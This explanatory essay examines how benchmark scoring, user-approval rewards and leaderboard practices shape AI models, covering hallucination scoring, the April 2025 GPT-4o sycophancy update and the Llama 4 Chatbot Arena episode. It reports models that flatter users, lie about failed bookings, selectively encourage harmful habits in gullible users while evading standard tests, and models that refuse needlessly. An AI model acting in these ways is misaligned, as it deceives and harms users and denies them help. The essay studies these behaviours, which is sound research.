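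In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of score would affect a decision to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered both errors and accuracy in all four of the leading early-2026 models they tested. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 percent, so a team choosing by accuracy would have rejected the method. A team using a score with a one-point penalty for each error would have adopted it, because GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

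When the researchers included the scoring rule in each question, the method helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the instructions forbade abstaining, so the researchers changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

They also ran the two smaller OpenAI models again. When the question included no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini (the gpt-5-thinking-mini of the earlier table) declined to answer 63.2 percent of the questions and got 16.0 percent right, while o4-mini got 20.6 percent right. When both models were told always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent, so o4-mini's lead had come entirely from its greater readiness to guess.

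These experiments show that accuracy scores would mislead a team that relied on them. They are not evidence that any company dropped a useful method for this reason, and OpenAI released the cautious model despite its lower accuracy.

Right-or-wrong scoring affects models more directly when developers use it as the training reward. In a pilot experiment, *KARL* (2026) found that such a reward improved accuracy but stopped the model from abstaining at all, which led to many hallucinations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information before answering, likewise concludes that a right-or-wrong reward cannot teach a model when to decline. This evidence is stronger than any for the indirect route, but it concerns the choice of reward. Changing a public benchmark's scoring would fix the reward only if developers copied the new rule into training, and some rewards,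 such as user ratings, don't come from benchmarks at all.

### Whether models can apply the rule

A confidence threshold doesn't help a model that cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, which supplies an incentive but not the ability to make that estimate. OpenAI responds that recognising one's limits can be easier than knowing the facts. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

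Models have done badly in tests of the rule, only partly because they misjudge how likely they are to be right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still answered nearly every question. The researchers then overrode the models' decisions by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of ten or more, this raised the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

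So the models' stated confidence carried useful information that they had not acted on, but it was still inaccurate. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89 percent confidence on average, and its stated confidence missed its actual accuracy by about 50 points. Even with the threshold applied for them, all ten models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering none of these very hard questions.

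The four models in Kalai's 2026 study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished whether a model abstains from whether it follows the threshold, which these studies had mixed together. He tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, however, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one point, whereas models following the threshold would have abstained more often.

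In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models no longer had to estimate their own accuracy, only to compare the stated probability with the threshold, but their choices still barely responded to the threshold.

One remedy is to have an ordinary program make the comparison, using an estimate of the model's confidence corrected against questions with known answers. Moon found that this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 when the correction came from the same question set. When he applied a correction from one question set to another, the program did worse than the line at t = 0.75. Developers would usually face the second situation, because users' questions do not come from a known set.

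### Needless refusals

A model that declines too often also fails its users, and the threshold rule accounts for this. At t = 0.75, declining a question that the model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly gives up an expected 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. But a model that applies the rule badly can still decline far too often. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions when told to answer whenever it was at least 10 percent confident.

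Penalties in training can make this worse. Many reinforcement-learning methods sample several attempts at one question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose that early in training a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, with six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions at 0. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces abstaining. The same would happen with any reward that scores abstaining above a wrong answer. Once the model abstains in all eight attempts, the scores are equal and it learns nothing from them, even if a ninth attempt would have found the answer. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap", and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for a similar collapse.

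Several teams have found ways to train models to abstain without refusing too often. *KARL* first lets the model explore what it can answer and only later trains it to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* sets the reward for refusing at one minus the model's estimated success rate on that question. If the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, refusing earns 0.2 and trying earns 0.8 on average. The method also deducts reward when the model refuses too many questions in a batch. Beam's developers chose questions on which sampled attempts included abstentions and either right or wrong answers, so that there were always different outcomes to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model learned to abstain selectively, and it reports accuracy, errors and abstentions separately because a single score can hide too much caution.

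Other training experiments are encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), hallucinations on hard maths problems fell quickly as the threshold rose, while accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that its method lets users set the confidence target and largely preserves general abilities.

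Moon had less success with a 7-billion-parameter model. When he trained it with two thresholds, it did not follow new ones consistently. With four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test he had set in advance. Training can clearly make a model abstain more, but getting it to abstain by the right amount for any stated threshold is harder, and the results so far conflict.

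### Penalised benchmarks and error rates in 2026

SimpleQA already counted declined questions separately from wrong ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many right answers and few wrong ones, but companies often quoted only the accuracy. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark whose headline score penalises wrong answers. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and a refusal counts as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) justify the penalty in *AA-Omniscience* much as Kalai does, arguing that most benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence in later training.

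The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", unusually defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that answers 90 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100 percent.

Some models' rates on this measure have fallen a great deal in a year. When the benchmark launched, Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest rates, at 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 for GPT-5.1 and 64 for Grok 4. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists two versions of Gemini 4 at 4 percent. In October the company dropped questions that nearly every model answers correctly, but that can hardly explain the fall, because such questions seldom enter this calculation.

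Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. These figures imply that it got about 12 percent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. Even the model with the best net score would then have a hallucination rate of about 57 percent, meaning that it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

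The hallucination rate would be a poor target on its own, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8 percent. The net score does not reward refusing everything.

Nobody has shown that the new scoring caused the improvement. Developers were also working on hallucinations for other reasons, and companies do not publish how they choose between versions. The Beam developers report their AA-Omniscience results, so at least one team pays attention to a benchmark that penalises errors.

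The net score also fixes the threshold at 50 percent for every question. A model that is 60 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, whether the question is about a film or a drug dose. At a threshold of 90 percent, the same answer would lose 3 points on average.

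## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval as a reward

Companies can check a chatbot's factual answers against an answer key, but nobody can write one for whether it was tactful, encouraging or worth talking to, so they also ask their users. In April 2025 OpenAI used customers' reactions both to train an update to ChatGPT and to decide whether to release it. The new version flattered people so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts or good judgement don't support doing so.

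### What the update changed

At the time, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is longer and describes the training.

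OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's written guidelines, and appeals to users. Developers decide how much each reward counts. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (details from a user's earlier conversations) and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

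In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

An invented example shows how weights could matter this much. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. The main reward gives 1 point more for correcting the belief than for agreeing with it, while the thumbs reward gives 2 points more for agreeing.

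- With weights of 80 and 20 percent, correcting leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points.
- With weights of 60 and 40 percent, agreeing leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training then does to the model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements.) They study an idealised form of training that raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the simple case above, where every agreeing reply earns the same reward and so does every correction, their result reduces to

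new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × agreement's lead)

where β is how hard training pushes. Say the model agrees 30 percent of the time before training, and β is 5. With the first weights, the lead is −0.4 and agreement falls to about 5 percent. With the second, the lead is 0.2 and agreement rises to about 54 percent. Users' ratings are the same in both cases.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time, the second weights would have raised that to less than 3 percent. Shapira and colleagues also show that when training optimises strongly for reward, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections earn more on average. Rare large errors can ruin selection in a similar way when a score has heavy tails.

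### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

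By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. It started a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled the update back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases span a much longer period than the few days the April update was live, and they cannot show how often flattery was the cause.

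### How the release decision went wrong

The engineers had made many versions of the update, which then went through several checks:

1. *Offline evaluations* test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good.
2. *Safety evaluations* looked mostly for help given to malicious users, and for bad answers to high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide. The company kept a handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety.
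3. *A/B tests* gave these versions to a small share of users and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.
4. *Expert testers* talked to the model to judge how it behaved, which staff called a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the checks. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

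The sources differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and employees opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against several sets of good numbers, and they released the model because users in the test had liked it. A sycophancy score would have given the testers a number to cite too. HH also did well on the share of users who returned daily or weekly, which had become an important measure at the company.

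The added reward and the A/B tests failed together because both relied on user approval. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces flattery, and a test that counts them shows an improvement. The A/B tests therefore could not serve as the independent second check that Garrabrant recommends. Testing the model on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

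The offline evaluations depended less on user approval, but they did not test for sycophancy. They probably had this gap before OpenAI added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, since the March version was also sycophantic and still reached the public.

### Why approval departs from benefit

A rating records how a reply felt to one person soon after reading it. People enjoy being agreed with, and they often cannot tell whether advice was good until much later. They also cannot see everything an assistant did or left out. A compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the fiftieth time. In its first account of the update, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

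*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured approval and one kind of benefit in the same experiments. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. They set the chatbot to endorse what some participants had done and to disapprove of what the rest had done. Those who got endorsement rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute.

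Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would have picked the one that left people less willing to reconcile.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from being told off. They also mostly measured people's intentions. However, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people still rated the replies higher in quality.

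Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51 percent of cases. Sycophancy was therefore common across the industry, not limited to one update.

### A 2024 experiment with simulated users

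Five months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published a laboratory version of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

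In one setting, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to indulge. They rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

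Most real users would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users respond this way. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

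Average scores can miss such behaviour. If a model changes how it treats 2 percent of users, the overall share of good ratings can change by at most 2 percentage points, and in this case it would rise. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2 percent of such users and found no difference from the original model.

Their remedies worked only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did, however, improve the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking.

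The researchers had chosen settings where they expected trouble, and they admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. GPT-4o's flattery was also much less selective, which is one reason the public noticed it quickly. The experiment is better evidence of what rating-based training can produce than of how often it does so in real products.

### OpenAI's changes and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give expert testers more weight, try some models on volunteers first and announce even small updates. It also planned to weight user feedback more towards long-term satisfaction.

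GPT-5, released in August 2025, put sycophancy into the training loop. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports these results on an offline test, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest version) | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

The test on its own is weak evidence, because sycophancy scores had become a training target and OpenAI does not say whether it used a different grader for the test. The company also checked a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests, and found sycophancy 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. On a related problem, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media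 found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent by the company's own measure.

Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI made it warmer, adding phrases like "Good question", and said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. User approval could still influence how OpenAI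 developed the model, even with a better reward in training.

OpenAI faced a similar conflict between measures in August 2026, when it released new default models for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 96.7 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the disagreement. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave good results from live tests more weight than a warning, but this time the live tests checked for bad replies instead of relying on user approval.

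*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models from several companies on claims that called for some challenge. The share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 percent across models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised that share in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average, with increases of 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A sycophancy test that leaves out the user's stored details could therefore make a model look less sycophantic than it is in use.

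### The case for keeping user feedback

Ratings do contain useful information, because users know what they wanted and often know when they did not get it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' complaints also exposed the problem with the April update within days, after the company's own checks had not stopped it.

People's preferences may also favour flattery less than the incident suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between replies and measured how often people preferred the more agreeable one. In a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9 percent and equally agreeable in the rest, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset gathered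 from people in five countries. People often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in the leaderboard votes and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether the data reward bad agreement can therefore depend on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge. The researchers did not train models on these collections, and Shapira's analysis shows that hard enough training can turn a small, consistent preference into a large change in behaviour.

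Replacing users with an AI grader can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness. One set told the grader to reward replies that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model on instructions favouring the value and another on instructions favouring its opposite. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9 percent among the copies trained to favour the values and 36.9 percent among those trained to favour the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, so the 3-point difference is weak evidence about typical AI graders.

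Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the learned reward but subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply it, developers would need a reliable way to recognise when a reply agrees with a false belief. They can also use feedback to find failures without rewarding approval. For its 2026 models, OpenAI built a test from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and had a grader with web access check the new models' answers. A model cannot raise its score on this test by pleasing users.

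## Chatbot Arena and the release of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by which answers its visitors prefer. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. By 2025 it was the best-known ranking of chatbots. That April, Meta advertised a very high score on it for a new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the version with that score was not the one people could download. The episode drew attention to two ways of raising a rating without making a model more useful. A company can test many versions and publish only the highest score, which may be partly luck, or it can tune a model to the visitors' taste.

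### How votes become ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting before picking a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect the result. Visitors also write their own prompts, which makes the test harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the first nine months and found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

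The operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. On Arena's scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 20 points gives a 53 percent chance of winning, 100 points gives 64 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. A program searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. This works even if two models have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The method also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C.

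Each rating has a confidence interval, so Chiang and colleagues count a model as clearly behind another only if the two models' intervals do not overlap. A model's rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, so several models can share first place.

### What Meta submitted and what it released

Meta made Llama 4 Maverick available for download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), highlighted a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which The Decoder reported was enough for second place. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", and readers could easily miss that this was a different model from the one they could download.

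Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on the leaderboard than it did elsewhere. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called Meta's wording "sneaky" and criticised the company for not releasing the model behind its main result. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, changed their rules and said they were adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

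Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Chatbot Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The released model was not weak either. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th on an index of general ability, out of the 101 models tracked at its release. But a developer who downloaded it expecting the second-best chatbot in the world would have been disappointed.

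Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (covered in Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, January 2026). According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI organisation. LeCun is not an ideal witness, because he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach.

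### The best of 27 versions

Meta had also tested many other versions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and tried to work out who had made the anonymous models. They found 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies received the scores privately and did not have to publish them. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

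Suppose a company tests 27 versions that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1400. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes between evenly matched models would leave. The expected maximum of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2. The best score will therefore be about

1400 + 2 × 10 = 1420

The company can publish a score of 1420 for a model no better than the other 26. With the same error, picking the best of two versions adds about 6 points, the best of ten adds 15 and the best of fifty adds 22. Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions.

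A difference of twenty points barely changes a model's chance of winning any one vote, but it can move the model many places in the ranking. In September 2026, the top ten models all scored between 1492 and 1507, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually deserved. If noise and true ratings each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the scores is about 14, and the best of 27 versions scores about 28 points above the average. By the earlier noise formula, half of that lead is due to luck.

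Retesting the winner on fresh votes would remove the effect of luck. In the example with equal versions, the winner's score on the new votes alone would average 1400. Combining the new votes with the old ones would reduce the overstatement more slowly. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an overstatement of 20 points would shrink to about 20 × 1,200/3,200, or 7.5 points.

Singh and colleagues ran a small test of this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11, so a 17-point difference is within the range expected from chance. A company could still have published only the higher score. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger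 model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operators knows how much Meta gained in this way, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. The operators said Meta had customised the experimental version to suit people's preferences, so luck was probably not the only reason for its high score.

### Who gets the votes and the data

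Private tests also give companies data, since every contest sends them a real person's question. Singh and colleagues estimated how this data was divided, using records from January 2024 to April 2025 that covered 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers.

| Recipient | Estimated share of data (%) |
|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 61.4 |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4 |
| of which Google | 19.2 |
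| 83 open-weight models | 29.7 |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9 |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private.)

The site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent. The operators had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ratings as well as how the data is divided. If visitors start asking more programming questions, a retired model good at programming cannot win the new contests, and its old results still affect its opponents' ratings.

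Past prompts help a developer prepare for future ones because visitors repeat some of them. In Cohere's records, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues measured how much such data could help by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

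| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting to the leaderboard. The higher win rate supports them, but the fall in general knowledge is weak evidence, because training a chatbot on real people's questions could make it more helpful without teaching it more facts. Real questions from another website would have been a better check.

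### The operators' reply

In a published reply, Arena disputed most of the main claims in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The later version of the paper changed some of them, which settled part of the argument.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open models received only 8.8 percent of the data. | This leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. With them, the share is 40.9 percent. | Largely settled. The later version lists both kinds, for a total of 38.6 percent. |
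| Private testing can add 100 points. | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive. | Partly settled. The later version gives about 50 points for 20 versions, but one of its summaries still has 100 points for ten. |
| Identical copies received different scores. | The margins of error overlap. | Settled. The later version prints the margins. |
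| The policy on private testing was unstated. | Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. | Settled for the future. Arena promised to state that companies may test several versions, and its policy now does. |
| A few large companies received special treatment. | Any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Cohere had tested nine, more than OpenAI or xAI. | Open. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab testing privately and suspect that only some providers knew they could. |
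| Arena data can improve performance by 112 percent. | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result does not apply to the live leaderboard. | Settled as to what the experiment measured. Nobody has published the gain on the live site. |

Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible. With 3,000 votes per version, the error between evenly matched models is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal versions would gain about 14 points by chance. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave a larger number partly because the versions it simulated differed in true quality. Arena argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair defence of the part of the lead that reflects real quality, but it doesn't justify publishing a score that also includes the gain from chance.

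Arena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said this was to give visitors a better experience. Its rating calculation gives less weight to contests between pairs that meet often, so appearing more often does not directly raise a model's rating, but it does give the model's developer more data.

### Tuning to the voters' taste

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's rating, but not the effect of tuning. If visitors like long, cheerful answers with plenty of headings, new visitors will probably like them too. A company can therefore raise a model's rating by changing its writing style, and the gain will remain however many times the model is retested.

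The operators already had a way to estimate this effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length alone, the corrected model is

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + c × (A's length − B's length)/(A's length + B's length)

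The program estimates c and the strengths together from the votes. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length from question to question. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative, so 20 extra words matter more when the answers are short.

If two models are equally strong but one writes 600 words where the other writes 200, the length term is 400/800, or 0.5. If c were 0.4 (an invented value), the longer answer would have log-odds of 0.2 and win 55 percent of the time. The ordinary calculation would rate the wordier model about 35 points higher, while the corrected one would attribute that lead to length and rate the two models equally.

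In the real votes, length had a much larger effect than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

According to The Decoder, the same correction lowered Meta's experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, so length and formatting explain only part of its high rank. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the correction, and the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell noticeably. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

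The correction can remove too much or too little. Answers that explain their reasoning tend to be both longer and better, and the correction may discount part of that real advantage as style. A model's style can also win votes in ways that none of the features capture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials, which could vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

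People also want a chatbot to be friendly and to lay out its answers clearly, so correcting rankings for these qualities isn't always right. Someone choosing a model for casual conversation might prefer the uncorrected ranking, while someone who needs accurate medical summaries would probably do better with the corrected one.

### Rules and use in 2026

Arena has since changed its rules to address much of what happened in 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score published before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had recommended.

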